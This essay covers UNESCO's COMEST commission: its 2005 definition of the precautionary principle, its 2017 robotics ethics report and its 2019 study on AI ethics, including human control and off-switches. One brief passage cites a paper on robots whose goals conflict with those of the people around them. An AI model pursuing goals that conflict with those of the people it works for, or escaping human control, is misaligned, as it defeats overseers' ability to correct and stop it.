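# UNESCO's COMEST and the Ethics of Technology: From the Precautionary Principle to the Recommendation on AI

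## COMEST and its 2005 report on the precautionary principle

COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, advises UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The acronym comes from the commission's French name. UNESCO decided in 1997 to create it. In *COMEST*, Sydnes (2021) traces the decision to a concern that ignoring the harmful side effects of scientific advances would erode public trust in science as a whole. The commission has published reports on subjects such as water, energy, nanotechnology and, in 2017, robotics.

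UNESCO's Executive Board adopted the commission's founding rules, the *Statutes of the COMEST* (1998), on 7 May 1998. The statutes provide for 18 members, whom UNESCO's Director-General appoints after consulting national commissions and academies of science. Members serve four years, renewable once, and sit in a personal capacity rather than as government representatives. They may come from science, engineering, law, philosophy, culture, religion or politics. COMEST's *Members of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge* (2014) lists an economist from Madagascar as president, and members including a human geneticist from Qatar and a Belgian nuclear physicist who had been a government minister.

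Under its statutes, COMEST advises UNESCO on its ethics programme, watches for "early signs of risk situations", counsels decision-makers and encourages exchange between scientists, politicians and the public. It has no binding powers. After each session it gives a report with recommendations to the Director-General, who must pass the results to UNESCO's governing bodies and any other bodies the proposals concern. Sydnes writes that the reports then go to the General Conference, the assembly of member states, for discussion and adoption, but the statutes require only that the results be passed on. In describing its functions, UNESCO places COMEST under "laboratory of ideas" and lists standard-setting separately.

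### The working definition

The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that people should act against a possible serious harm before science has established that the harm is real. It appeared in a West German clean-air bill of 1970 under the name *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and by 2005 more than 60 international agreements included some version of it. Because these versions differed, UNESCO and COMEST asked six experts for a clear definition. Matthias Kaiser, who directed Norway's research ethics committee for science and technology, chaired the group, and Jeroen van der Sluijs of Utrecht University was its rapporteur. The other members included a philosopher and a judge of a provincial supreme court in Argentina. COMEST adopted their text in Bangkok in March 2005, according to *The Precautionary Principle* (Jeroen, 2005), a notice on the website NUSAP net. The Spanish edition is UNESCO's *Informe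 del Grupo de Expertos sobre el principio precautorio* (2005).

Hattingh, a COMEST member, gives the definition in English in the lecture *Ethical implications of scientific uncertainty in the context of climate change*. Under this definition, when anything people do might cause "morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain", steps "shall be taken" to prevent or reduce that harm. Nearly every word of the definition needs explaining, and the experts explained most of them.

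The experts consider harm morally unacceptable if it meets any one of four conditions: it threatens human life or health; it is serious and effectively irreversible; it is unfair to present or future generations; or someone imposes it "without adequate consideration of the human rights of those affected". A fairly modest harm can therefore qualify if it is unfair or imposed without adequate regard for people's rights. The experts included future generations partly because cost-benefit analysts usually value a dollar gained or lost in fifty years at less than a dollar today. Later damage therefore counts for less in their analysis, however the people living then may view it.

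Plausibility is a test of the hypothesis that an activity causes harm. The hypothesis must fit established knowledge and describe a causal mechanism or, if the mechanism is unknown, rest on evidence of a possible statistical correlation. It fails if it requires scientists to reject well-supported theories or accept radically new and unknown processes. Simple hypotheses count as more plausible than convoluted ones. The test does not assess how probable the harm is. The experts use an example from the philosopher David Resnik, in which a person who finds a lump in their skin has enough reason to see a doctor if cancer is a serious possibility, even if they don't think it likely.

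The uncertainty in question is the kind that resists numbers. The usual formula for risk is

risk = probability × harm,

and it is useless when nobody can supply the first term. Decision theorists distinguish a choice under *risk*, where the outcomes and their probabilities are known, from one under *uncertainty*, where the outcomes are known but the probabilities are not, and from one under *ignorance*, where even the list of outcomes is incomplete. Maximising expected value is the standard rule for the first case. There is no agreed rule for the other two, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* presents such principles as one proposal for filling the gap. The experts see a germ of precaution in the maximin rule, under which one picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They also concede its drawback, which is that people who follow it tend to pass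 up opportunities.

Precautionary actions must come before the harm does. They must be proportional to its possible seriousness, and those who choose them must consider their good and bad effects and the moral implications "of both action and inaction". The choice should come out of a participatory process, and it stays open to revision as research continues. The actions can restrict a practice, contain damage, make a system more resilient, or ban an activity outright. The experts are wary of bans, which they describe as often a panic reaction, and an easy one, since a government can announce a prohibition and let the activity carry on. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Prudent precaution* (2008) similarly treats precaution as a careful way of handling uncertainty, without settling the outcome in advance.

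The principle also applies only when research cannot resolve the uncertainty in the short term and delay would make an effective response much harder or more expensive. An annex lists cases where the principle does not apply. One is a harm that is merely improbable, though the experts make an exception for outcomes on the scale of human extinction. Another is a reversible harm, where waiting for the first signs has few drawbacks. A third is a harm confined to people who take up the activity voluntarily and know the risks.

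### Prevention and the Rio Declaration

Where reliable figures exist, the experts apply an older principle, prevention, under which regulators agree on an acceptable level of risk and keep the activity below it. Asbestos shows how a problem moves from precaution to prevention as evidence accumulates. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, warned of the dust in 1898, and in 1906 a report from a French factory described the deaths of 50 women textile workers. The European Union banned asbestos nearly a century later. In 1965 the link between asbestos and mesothelioma, a usually fatal cancer, was plausible but unproven; by 1993 the danger was widely recognised. A Dutch study cited by the UNESCO experts estimated that a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of a projected 52,600 victims in the Netherlands and saved €19 billion of €30 billion in costs.

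The study benefits from hindsight because it starts from a suspicion that turned out to be right. A fair test of precaution would also count the unfounded ones, and the experts accept that an over-strict principle would produce too many false alarms. Still, the asbestos figures show how much harm waiting for proof can do. David Gee makes a similar point about smoking in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, arguing that the chance for precaution came in the 1950s and 1960s and that by the 1990s only the prevention of known harm was left. But the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* quotes the European Commission's admission that no sharp line divides precaution from prevention, because all science carries some doubt.

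The best-known earlier formulation is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at the 1992 United Nations environment conference. It provides that, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Hattingh points to the triple negative in this wording. The UNESCO experts call it rather weak, since it obliges a government only to consider acting.

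| | Rio, Principle 15 (1992) | COMEST (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any of four kinds of unacceptable harm, to people or the environment |
| Evidence | Anything short of full certainty | A scientifically plausible hypothesis |
| Consequence | Uncertainty is no excuse for delay | Action to avoid or diminish the harm |
| Limits | Cost-effective measures, according to each state's capabilities | Measures in proportion to the harm, after weighing action and inaction |

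The change in the evidence row matters more than it may seem, because full scientific certainty never exists. As LSE's *Risky Business* observes, the Rio wording therefore makes the principle look relevant to everything. COMEST instead requires plausibility, a minimum standard that a claim can fail to meet. The change in the third row is smaller than "shall" suggests, because the possible actions range from monitoring to prohibition.

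The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) cites UNESCO's definition alongside those of the European Commission and the European Environment Agency, and the OECD takes its list of the principle's common elements from COMEST. But the 2005 report did not settle what the principle means. Both institutions also report that no universally accepted definition exists, and the OECD mentions academic work that found at least 19 definitions.

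### An example: organs from pigs

The report's worked example is xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs, such as a pig's heart, into people. The worry is infection, particularly by a pig virus called PERV. For PERV to endanger human health, seven things have to be true. As of 2005, laboratory studies had shown the first two, that the virus is present in the donor pig's cells and can infect human cells. Experiments on mice with weakened immune systems had shown the next two, that it can escape from the transplanted organ and infect the recipient's tissue. Nobody had shown the last three, that it can multiply there, spread to other people, and make them ill.

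The harm qualifies because it threatens human life and health and an epidemic might be irreversible. The sixth link is important here, though the experts do not say so. A patient who accepts a pig's heart knowingly accepts the danger to themselves, and if the danger stopped there, the exception for informed volunteers would apply. The principle covers this case because infection could spread to people who never agreed to the risk.

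The hypothesis is plausible too. Scientists had evidence for four links and could not rule out the other three, and there was a precedent in the widely known theory that HIV descends from monkey viruses that adapted to human hosts. The uncertainty is also of the kind the principle covers, because the overall probability cannot be calculated. That would require multiplying the probabilities of all seven steps, each given the ones before it, and three of them are unknown. If any of the three were zero, there would be no danger to the public. Researchers would have to perform the transplants to learn what happens in human recipients, which would create the risk they are trying to study. Finally, once an infection is circulating, it may be too late to act.

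The experts conclude that precautionary measures may be appropriate but do not choose one. A ban would remove the danger, but also the hope of patients who have no human donor. Allowing a few closely monitored operations would preserve some of that hope and leave some of the danger. Decision-makers can use the definition to judge whether precaution may be appropriate, but they have to weigh the possible measures themselves.

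### Does precaution forbid everything?

Critics have made that weighing their main target. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) collects their objections and defends the principle. The most damaging objection comes from Neil Manson, Cass Sunstein and others, who argue that the principle undermines itself because precautionary measures carry their own dangers. Banning a pesticide in a poor country may let malaria spread, and restricting genetically modified crops or nuclear power may leave later generations short of food or energy. If possible harm is a reason to reject a technology, it is also a reason to reject the ban, and the principle then rules out every option, including doing nothing.

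One reply is that only plausible harms count. This rules out fanciful objections on either side, but it does not resolve the pesticide case, where both dangers are plausible. Malaria is well understood, so a regulator who could estimate the extra deaths would be dealing with prevention, and precaution would, oddly, apply only to the less certain danger of the chemical.

Proportionality is a better reply to the charge of contradiction. The COMEST definition requires decision-makers to consider the negative effects of a precaution and the morality of not acting, not just the first plausible harm. A pesticide ban could fail this test if it would lead to many deaths from malaria. This removes the contradiction, but the outcome now depends on a comparison for which the definition supplies no scale. The experts acknowledge that the principle is not an algorithm and cannot guarantee consistency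 between cases. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) proves impossibility results for two plausible versions of the principle as a decision rule, which show how hard it is to reconcile such a rule with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. COMEST's principle is looser than a rule of that kind, but critics mean this looseness when they call it vague.

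The experts are not entirely consistent on this point. In their chapter on ethics, they hold that people bear more responsibility for what they do than for what they fail to do, and that acting on too little knowledge can be blameworthy even when the expected benefits are large. Both claims favour holding back. Later they discuss a country with an AIDS epidemic that permits an experimental drug with unknown and possibly fatal side effects. They think this may be justified, but describe it as a departure from the principle. Under their own definition it need not be one, because the comparison should include the deaths that would result from withholding the drug.

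### Harm without consent

Petrenko and McArthur (2011), as reported by Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, tried to give "morally unacceptable" a firmer meaning. They argue that the decisive question is whether the harm may fall on people who have not freely and knowingly agreed to the risk. It may be acceptable to play Russian roulette on oneself but not on someone else, however small the chance of a shot and however much a third party stands to gain. On this reading, the principle governs who may expose whom to danger, without weighing costs against benefits.

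Parts of the COMEST text already point this way, notably the exception for volunteers and the statement that decisions affecting others need their consent or, where that is impracticable, serious consultation. But the definition also covers irreversible harm to the environment itself, which cannot give consent.

Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar accept the moral claim that people should not be exposed to risk without their consent, but deny that it can serve as a rule for public policy. Their counterexample is road traffic. There is little doubt that cars kill people who never agreed to the risk, through crashes and pollution. Societies allow this because cars make transport faster and cheaper, but providing such transport is not a moral duty that could outweigh the duty to respect consent. If the consent rule were binding, ordinary transport policy would be immoral. They conclude that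 precaution is a political principle, which a community applies by balancing protection from risks people have not agreed to against its other aims.

They turn this into a pattern of argument with five premises: the technology brings some benefit; it is scientifically plausible that it causes a certain harm; the harm is significant; the potential victims would not knowingly agree to the harm in any morally acceptable situation; and the benefit would not make up for the harm. If all five hold, the community should use a safer alternative, failing that, add measures to reduce the harm, or failing that, ban the technology until new evidence arrives.

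They apply the pattern to a 2001 dispute in which Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to act against British plants that were to release nuclear waste into the Irish Sea. Britain answered that Ireland had shown no reasonable grounds for concern, and two judges who thought the principle relevant wanted the burden of proof shifted away from Ireland. Under the proposed pattern, neither country would have to prove how likely the harm was. The tribunal would ask whether there was a plausible scientific account of how the discharges could injure living things. This is close to COMEST's test, although COMEST's experts also put the main burden of showing safety on whoever proposes the activity.

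The order of responses improves on the 2005 text, which offers a range of measures but little guidance on which to try first. The consent premise helps less with the self-defeat objection, because people who catch malaria after a pesticide ban did not consent either. The pattern avoids forbidding both the spraying and the ban because its fifth premise compares benefit with harm. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar leave that comparison to public debate in each community.

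## The 2017 robotics report: matching rules to machines, and how machines change values

The uncertainty about pig organs concerned a virus that researchers did not yet know enough about. Robots that learn posed a different problem for COMEST, because even their makers may be unable to predict what they will do. The commission addressed this problem in a report on robotics ethics adopted in September 2017. This section relies on what others, including the commission's president at the time, have published about the report, not on the report itself.

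### How the report came about

The project grew out of a concern with weapons. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, an international organisation of scientists who work on war and disarmament, has a seat on COMEST by right. The physicist John Finney held it from 2012 to 2017 on behalf of Pugwash's president. Finney raised the subject at COMEST's 2012 meeting, and in March 2013 British Pugwash brought fourteen experts together at the University of Birmingham. British Pugwash's *The ethics of military robotics* (2013) records that they discussed civilian robots (including those for policing), remotely controlled weapons and autonomous weapons. They concluded that service robots were spreading faster than people were working out how to use them ethically.

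COMEST's first response, in May 2013, was to agree only to consider including the issue in its future work, according to British Pugwash's *The ethics of developing technologies*. Four years later its working group on robotics met in Quebec, alongside a colloquium on robots and society at Université Laval. The colloquium led to a book, *La société robotisée*, in which Parizeau and Kash (2019) write that the discussions inspired the working group. Marie-Hélène Parizeau was then COMEST's president. The book is useful evidence of the ideas around the group, although each chapter gives only its author's views.

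### Deterministic and cognitive robots

COMEST characterises modern robots by four features, which Parizeau and Kash list as mobility, interactivity, communication and autonomy. Robots differ greatly in autonomy, and the commission used this difference to build what Altiorem's *Report of COMEST on robotics ethics* calls a "technology-based ethical framework". The framework is meant to match responsibility and rules to how a robot works, above all to how predictable it is.

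A deterministic robot follows a program that fixes its behaviour in advance. The automatic traffic lights that Wolverhampton installed in 1926, which changed at set intervals, are a very simple example. If such a machine goes wrong, an investigator can compare its behaviour with its program and look for the person who made the mistake. Finney (2019) therefore thinks that responsibility is clear in these cases and that the law can do most of the regulating.

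A cognitive robot learns from experience, from human teachers and potentially on its own, so its programmers do not write the rule behind each decision. Finney explains that people can at best estimate its behaviour statistically, and that the results may be catastrophic in surroundings unlike those it learned in. Suppose a care robot learns to lift patients in one hospital and then drops someone in another. The designer chose the learning method, staff at the first hospital supplied the examples, and the manufacturer decided the robot was ready for sale. All of them contributed to the accident, and perhaps none could have foreseen it.

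In the passages that Alliance VITA quotes, COMEST denies that any robot, however advanced, can bear ethical responsibility. It assigns that responsibility to those who design, make, sell or use the machine, and to the state. It therefore holds that people should keep control through measures such as an off-switch and traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct how the robot reached a decision. This ensures that somebody is answerable, but the quoted passages give no rule for dividing the responsibility among these parties.

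According to Gènéthique's *UNESCO's ethics commission publishes a report on robotics* (2017), COMEST intended its framework for every level of regulation, from engineers' codes of conduct to national laws and international conventions. Cognitive robots would need the whole range because a statute cannot prescribe the right response to situations that nobody can list in advance, as it can when it requires a factory robot to stop if someone opens the safety gate. More then depends on the judgement of the people who train, test and supervise the machine. Altiorem reports that COMEST wanted ethics in the study programmes of all professionals who design and make robots. The lawyer Charles-Étienne Daniel similarly argues in his chapter of *La société robotisée* that legislation is too rigid to keep up with interactive robots, so governments should also look to "soft law", which includes codes and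 guidelines.

### Does the contrast hold?

A program can determine everything a robot does without anyone being able to predict it. Imagine a machine with 40 sensors, each of which is either on or off. They can be in

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

different combinations, and an engineer who tested a thousand of them every second would need about 35 years to get through the list. That assumes the machine has no memory, so that earlier readings make no difference. The program settles every response in advance, but nobody will ever have seen most of them.

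Real robots are more complicated than this. *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention* points out that they often run on millions of lines of code, which can contain errors. It gives the example of a drone that the US military lost control of for more than thirty minutes in 2010. The drone flew towards Washington and entered restricted airspace before operators re-established communication.

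The contrast also fails in the other direction, because a robot can learn during development and then stop. Its engineers freeze the numerical settings produced by training. From then on, the same input gives the same output unless the engineers have added randomness. "Stochastic" is therefore the wrong word for this kind of machine, though Finney describes cognitive robots as partly stochastic. Its response to an unfamiliar scene is already fixed, even though nobody knows what it is until the scene occurs. The manufacturer can test the exact version it sells and replay a failure afterwards.

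Such a robot may still be hard to understand. Tomislav Bracanović, a philosopher and COMEST's vice-president when *La société robotisée* appeared, cites the Royal Society's description of many trained systems as "black boxes", which give accurate results even though their users may be unable to explain how.

| Robot | Same input, same response? | Can its makers foresee what it will do? | Does it change after sale? |
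|---|---|---|---|
| Short fixed program | Yes | Almost entirely | No |
| Very long fixed program | Yes | Only in part | No |
| Trained, then frozen | Usually | Only in part, and the reasons may be obscure | No |
| Still learning | Not over time | Less and less | Yes |

The last column probably matters most for responsibility. A company that sells a frozen robot has settled its behaviour as completely as one that sells a conventional program, and both can reasonably be held to the results of proper testing. If the robot keeps learning, its owner and users help to shape it, and the manufacturer's tests soon stop being an accurate description of its behaviour. COMEST's framework is well suited to robots that keep learning. It is too coarse if it treats every trained robot the same way, and following it would mean trusting large conventional programs too much.

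There is another reason to keep some version of the distinction. *Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI*, a January 2026 paper, observes that design standards can reduce the danger of a robot hitting someone. They do not cover a robot whose goals conflict with those of the people around it, a problem the paper connects with intelligent, autonomous machines.

### Seven values and a red line

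COMEST combined the framework with seven values: dignity, autonomy, privacy, avoiding harm, responsibility, beneficence and justice. Altiorem and Alliance VITA list autonomy, but Finney instead lists "interdependency" between humans, animals and the environment, perhaps because the commission treated the two together. He calls human responsibility the common thread. In his list, responsibility includes transparency and accountability, beneficence includes proportionality and cultural diversity, and justice includes equality and non-discrimination.

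In the text that Alliance VITA quotes, dignity belongs to human beings, however human an android looks and however much a robot can learn. Bracanović is less sure where the boundary lies. He readily denies moral status to deterministic robots, which he compares to the mechanical flute player and duck of the eighteenth-century inventor Jacques de Vaucanson. But he argues that if rationality earns a being moral consideration, people will have to assess cognitive robots as serious candidates for it.

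COMEST treats avoiding harm as a "red line", which connects its work on robotics to Pugwash's original concern. The commission recommended a complete ban on developing and using autonomous weapons, according to British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*. Finney explains the reasoning that such weapons cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians or judge whether an attack is proportionate, and that even if they could, nobody may legitimately give a machine the authority to kill.

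COMEST also objected to armed drones, although a human pilot controls them remotely. Their operators can kill without danger to themselves, and targeted killing deprives the victim of a right to justice. The commission urged states to reconsider using them, as they had reconsidered anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers. This objection has little to do with how predictable the machine is. COMEST's classification of robots helps determine who is responsible for what a robot does, but deciding whether to use the robot at all requires the values.

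### Was this precaution?

COMEST's 2005 version of the precautionary principle calls for action against morally unacceptable harm that is plausible but uncertain. Cognitive robots seem an obvious case for it, since a serious accident may be plausible even if nobody can calculate its probability. Yet Finney's article, the introduction to *La société robotisée*, and the summaries by Altiorem, Alliance VITA, Gènéthique and British Pugwash do not mention the principle. These accounts are short and omit a great deal, so COMEST may still have appealed to it in 2017.

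According to Altiorem, COMEST advised introducing new robots carefully, openly and on a small scale, and studying their effects on "practices, experiences, interpretational frameworks, and values". This is the closest thing to precaution in these accounts, and it resembles the closely monitored transplants that the 2005 experts considered. But engineers run small trials for many reasons, so the resemblance is weak evidence that COMEST was applying its earlier principle.

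Parizeau's own chapter in *La société robotisée* comes closer to the 2005 concern about harm imposed on others. She regards the spread of robots through hospitals, schools and homes as a vast social experiment. Following COMEST's report, she calls for rules comparable to those that bioethics developed in the 1970s for experiments on humans. The comparison raises the question of consent, since a patient can decline a drug trial but may find it harder to avoid a robot that works throughout the ward.

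The last item on COMEST's list of effects for researchers to study was whether robots change people's values. This is unusual, since a company testing a new brake wants to know whether it stops the car and hardly expects it to change what drivers think is right.

### Verbeek and technological mediation

That question is central to the work of Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher of technology at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, who joined COMEST in 2016. He says in the university's *Peter-Paul Verbeek in UNESCO commission on ethics* that technology raises new ethical questions and also "will influence our ethical framework as a whole". He was an ordinary member when the commission adopted the robotics report, and became the commission's chair only in 2019, according to the university's *Peter-Paul Verbeek new chairman UNESCO commission*. He probably influenced the recommendation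 on trials, which is close to his thinking, but no published account identifies what he wrote, and the method COMEST proposed for the trials, Value Sensitive Design, did not originate with him. In Value Sensitive Design, designers identify the values at stake in a technology and take account of them from the start.

Verbeek's theory of technological mediation extends the work of Don Ihde, an American philosopher who studied how people perceive the world through their instruments. In *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, Verbeek (2008) applies this approach to ethics. He argues that technologies "help to constitute moral subjectivity", meaning that they help shape people as moral agents, including which choices and duties they see themselves as having.

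Verbeek's example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan shows the fetus on a screen without the woman's body around it, and parents may begin to think of it as a separate person. Verbeek noticed the change in his own family. In a passage that Public Discourse quotes, he writes that the scan not only offered a glimpse of the womb but also "reorganized the relations between our unborn child and ourselves".

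The scan also measures the fetus, and a doctor can compare the measurements with what is normal at that stage. The parents may then face a decision that earlier generations did not. The philosopher Catherine Mills writes that ultrasound reveals characteristics such as malformations or genitalia, and so makes it possible to base a decision about abortion on them. Once scans are routine, refusing one is also a choice, and the parents may feel responsible for it.

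The scan can influence parents in different ways. A clear image may strengthen their attachment to the fetus, while a worrying measurement may make them consider an abortion for the first time. Verbeek accepts that people still make the decision, but the scan has helped to determine what they are deciding about. He therefore calls moral agency a "hybrid affair" between humans and things, as quoted in *The Potential Mediating Role of the Artificial Womb*.

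Finney also describes a robot as an intermediary between its user and the outcome, and asks who is then responsible for the outcome. In Verbeek's theory, the intermediary can also change what the user considers a good outcome.

A chapter by Sandra Blouin in *La société robotisée* shows how this might happen on a dairy farm. A milking robot gives the farmer data about each cow, so the farmer comes to know the animals more through numbers and less through daily contact. The cows also become less used to people. The farmer's idea of "looking after the herd" can change without anyone arguing for a new view of animal welfare. COMEST had similar concerns about care robots. *Ethics and Occupational Health in the Contemporary World of Work* notes that the commission asked how these robots influence attitudes to disability and to the care of ill and old people.

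### Judging without a fixed standard

A technology is harder to judge if it changes people's values. Suppose robots take over much of the care of old people, and twenty years later almost everyone regards a robot's company as perfectly good care. They may have learned something, or the robots may have lowered their expectations. Asking them whether they are satisfied will not show which is true, because the robots helped form the standard they use to answer.

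Verbeek's reply draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault. For Foucault, ethics is partly about how people actively shape themselves as moral subjects, amid influences they did not choose. On this view, nobody has ever judged from a position outside all influence, so the lack of one is not a defect peculiar to technological societies. People can still find out how a technology affects them and help shape that effect. Expectant parents, for example, can decide before a scan what they want to learn from it. *The Technological Mediation of Morality*, a 2021 essay on Verbeek's theory, makes the hopeful point that although technology is never neutral, everyone who designs or uses it has some say in its moral significance.

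Verbeek's reply deals well with the demand for a completely neutral standpoint. The origin of a belief also does not show whether it is true, so parents who come to value a fetus more because they have seen it on a screen may be right or wrong to do so. But Verbeek gives no test for telling a good change from a bad one. For example, someone could study exactly how a care robot had lowered her expectations and still be content with the result.

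COMEST's seven values could supply such a test, although they fit awkwardly with Verbeek's theory. The commission treats dignity and human responsibility as settled, while Verbeek expects technology to influence the whole ethical framework. A workable compromise is to hold some values fixed while examining the others. For instance, researchers could ask whether a care robot gives patients more or less say over their day, and leave open whether people's understanding of dignity will change later.

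Small trials help here too, because while few people use a robot, others still have expectations it has not changed. Differences between countries can also help. In *La société robotisée*, Parizeau cites a 2012 European survey in which 34 per cent of respondents favoured banning robots from education, whereas in Japan robots have a good image and schools are trying them out. Comparing such views can expose assumptions that regular users no longer notice, though it does not show which view is correct.

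The opportunity does not last. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher who spoke at a UNESCO session on robots soon after the report's release, complains in the Social Trends Institute's *“Robot Ethics” Is Not an Oxymoron* that policymakers and philosophers often get involved only after people are already using a technology. If Verbeek is right, the technology may by then have changed the values they would use to judge it.

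## The 2019 study: from robots to AI, and the case for a Recommendation

In August 2018, eleven months after COMEST adopted the robotics report, UNESCO's Director-General asked the commission to study the ethics of artificial intelligence. COMEST formed an extended working group, whose text is dated 26 February 2019. A research centre in Ljubljana under UNESCO's auspices lists the text as COMEST's *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), with a notice that it is not exhaustive and does not necessarily represent the views of member states. UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo* (2019), which includes the text as an annex, made the case to member states for an international instrument on AI.

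Of the working group's 15 members, 11 came from COMEST and one was a UNESCO official. The three outsiders were Mark Latonero, who researched data and human rights at the American institute Data & Society; Vidushi Marda of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19; and the computer scientist John Shawe-Taylor of University College London. Verbeek and Parizeau coordinated the work, and Finney and Bracanović also took part, so people who knew the robotics report well helped write the new study. The group also drew on COMEST's work on the Internet of Things, everyday objects that exchange data over a network. According to ITU's *The Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence*, COMEST was preparing a report on that subject at the same time.

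### What sets AI apart

In the study, the group treats learning from examples as a basic difference between AI and earlier technologies. An engineer designs a bridge using the laws of mechanics, while someone building a machine-learning system can start with a large collection of examples and let the system find patterns in them. The system may predict well even though nobody has a theory of why its predictions come true, so scientists who rely on it have to decide whether an accurate prediction amounts to understanding.

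AI also has no fixed location. Inspectors can visit a chemical plant, but a company may train an AI system in one country and sell access to it in a hundred others. Private companies control much of the technology, and the group notes that the largest have almost unlimited computing power and data from billions of people. UNESCO's conclusion that lasting solutions are possible only at the global level is too strong, since a national or regional law can bind any company that wants to sell there. But countries with small markets have less leverage and stand to gain most from common rules.

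The remaining differences are built-in bias and decisions that nobody can fully predict or explain. Bias enters through the data and the choices developers make in training. UNESCO's 2019 documents call AI "not neutral" in this sense. The claim is narrower than Verbeek's, because even a system with perfectly balanced data could change what its users value.

In 2017, unpredictability distinguished cognitive robots, and here the group extends it to AI in general. This is too broad by the group's own definition, because its list of the branches of AI includes automated reasoning and knowledge representation, where programmers have traditionally written the rules themselves. The five differences describe machine learning, the kind of AI that worried people most in 2019 and still does.

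The group also distinguishes "strong" AI, a genuine intelligence as general as a human being's, from "weak" AI, which only imitates intelligence and can perform a limited number of narrowly defined tasks. By late 2026 the leading models no longer fit the description of weak AI, because a single model can write software, prove conjectures that had been open for decades and work through difficult medical cases. Whether such a model is genuinely intelligent is still disputed. The group's point about explanation has held up better, since researchers can now trace parts of what happens inside a large model but not enough to account fully for its decisions.

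### From types of machine to areas of life

In the robotics report, COMEST had based the rules on how predictable a machine was. The 2019 group instead organised its ethical discussion around education, science, culture and communication, and added peace, gender equality, the environment and Africa.

In education, the group wanted schools to teach critical thinking and a basic understanding of AI, and engineers to study ethics. In science, it asked for human evaluation of AI-based decisions. Its chapter on culture covers machines that produce art and the pay and rights of artists, and the group wanted AI to work in many languages. In communication, it was concerned about disinformation and media independence.

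These are UNESCO's own fields of work. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a working paper for the experts who later drafted the instrument, describes the central issues as those within the organisation's competence. The new arrangement therefore reflects UNESCO's mandate at least as much as any change of mind about robots. It does suit AI better in one respect, because the same language model can mark essays, summarise research and write news stories, and a classification by type of machine would group all three uses together. But regulators cannot use the new arrangement to identify which systems need the closest supervision, which was the purpose of the 2017 framework.

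Two of the examples show how much depends on how a technology is used. One is a system that counts the people in a crowd. A camera records the scene and software keeps only each person's outline, so the operator learns how many people are present but not who they are. The designers protected privacy by leaving out information the task does not need. This approach is much like Value Sensitive Design, which COMEST had recommended for trials of robots.

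The camera still captures faces for a moment, so the protection depends on the system discarding the original pictures before anyone can store or copy them. An outline may also identify someone with an unusual build or way of walking. Good design also doesn't determine whether anyone should count the crowd. The same software would work equally well for festival organisers, who have a strong reason to count people if they want to prevent a crush, and for a government that may have a bad reason to count protesters.

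The other example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use when someone reports that a child may be in danger. The tool searches public records about the family and produces a risk score, which a staff member considers when deciding whether to send an investigator. In the study, the group follows the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who argues that the tool draws too heavily on data about poor families and relies on indirect signs of abuse. The county has disputed her account.

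A small calculation shows how the problem can arise without anybody intending it. Take two groups of 10,000 families, one poor and one wealthy, in which abuse is equally common and affects 5 per cent of families, or 500 in each group. The poor families use public clinics and claim benefits, so officials see more of them and learn of 60 per cent of the cases. They learn of only 30 per cent among the wealthy. A system that learns from the records finds

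0.05 × 0.60 = 3 per cent of poor families

0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5 per cent of wealthy families

and treats the poor families as twice as dangerous, although the true rates are the same. If the county then investigates more poor families, it will discover more of their cases, and the next version of the system will learn from those records too. The figures are invented, and they do not show that the Allegheny tool has this fault. They show why accurate records are not enough to make a system fair.

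### Is a human "in the loop" enough?

The usual safeguard for such systems is to keep a human "in the loop" to approve or reject what the machine proposes. In the study, the group doubts that this is enough. Yet it also adopts the principle that AI should respect human autonomy by requiring human control "at all times", and UNESCO's summary adds, in connection with peace, that AI must never escape human control.

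The Allegheny case supports the doubt. A human worker already makes the decision there, but may give the score more weight than it deserves, particularly if they have many calls to answer and would be blamed for ignoring a high number. Even a confident worker cannot correct for missing records. If a wealthy family's private therapist never reported anything to the county, the worker will not see on the screen that anything is missing.

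Whether the two passages fit together depends on what control means. If it means that a person approves each decision, they conflict, because the principle would require a safeguard that the group considers inadequate. The principle would also be impossible to follow in many cases. A spam filter sorts messages faster than anyone can read them, and an AI agent working for hours on a programming task takes far more steps than a supervisor could approve one by one.

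The passages are compatible if control means that people can set a system's limits, find out how it is performing, stop it and change it. Approval by a person is then one part of control, useful in some cases but not enough on its own. This is the better reading, and it fits the off-switch and traceability that COMEST had wanted for robots. In Allegheny, it would shift attention from the person taking the call to the officials who choose the data, check the results and can withdraw the tool. But the words "at all times" suggest constant supervision, and a county could claim to meet that requirement just because a staff member has the last word.

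### The twelve principles

The group proposed twelve principles for a future instrument.

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Human rights | AI that meets international human rights standards |
| Inclusiveness | Diversity, no bias and no new digital divide |
| Flourishing | AI that improves the quality of life |
| Autonomy | Human control at all times |
| Explainability | Insight into how a system works |
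| Transparency | Openness about the data used in training |
| Awareness and literacy | Citizens who understand the basics of algorithms |
| Responsibility | Developers and companies that take ethics into account |
| Accountability | Arrangements for holding someone answerable for AI decisions |
| Democracy | Development and use in line with democratic principles |
| Good governance | Regular government reports on AI in policing, intelligence and security |
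| Sustainability | Benefits weighed against the environmental cost of the whole production cycle |

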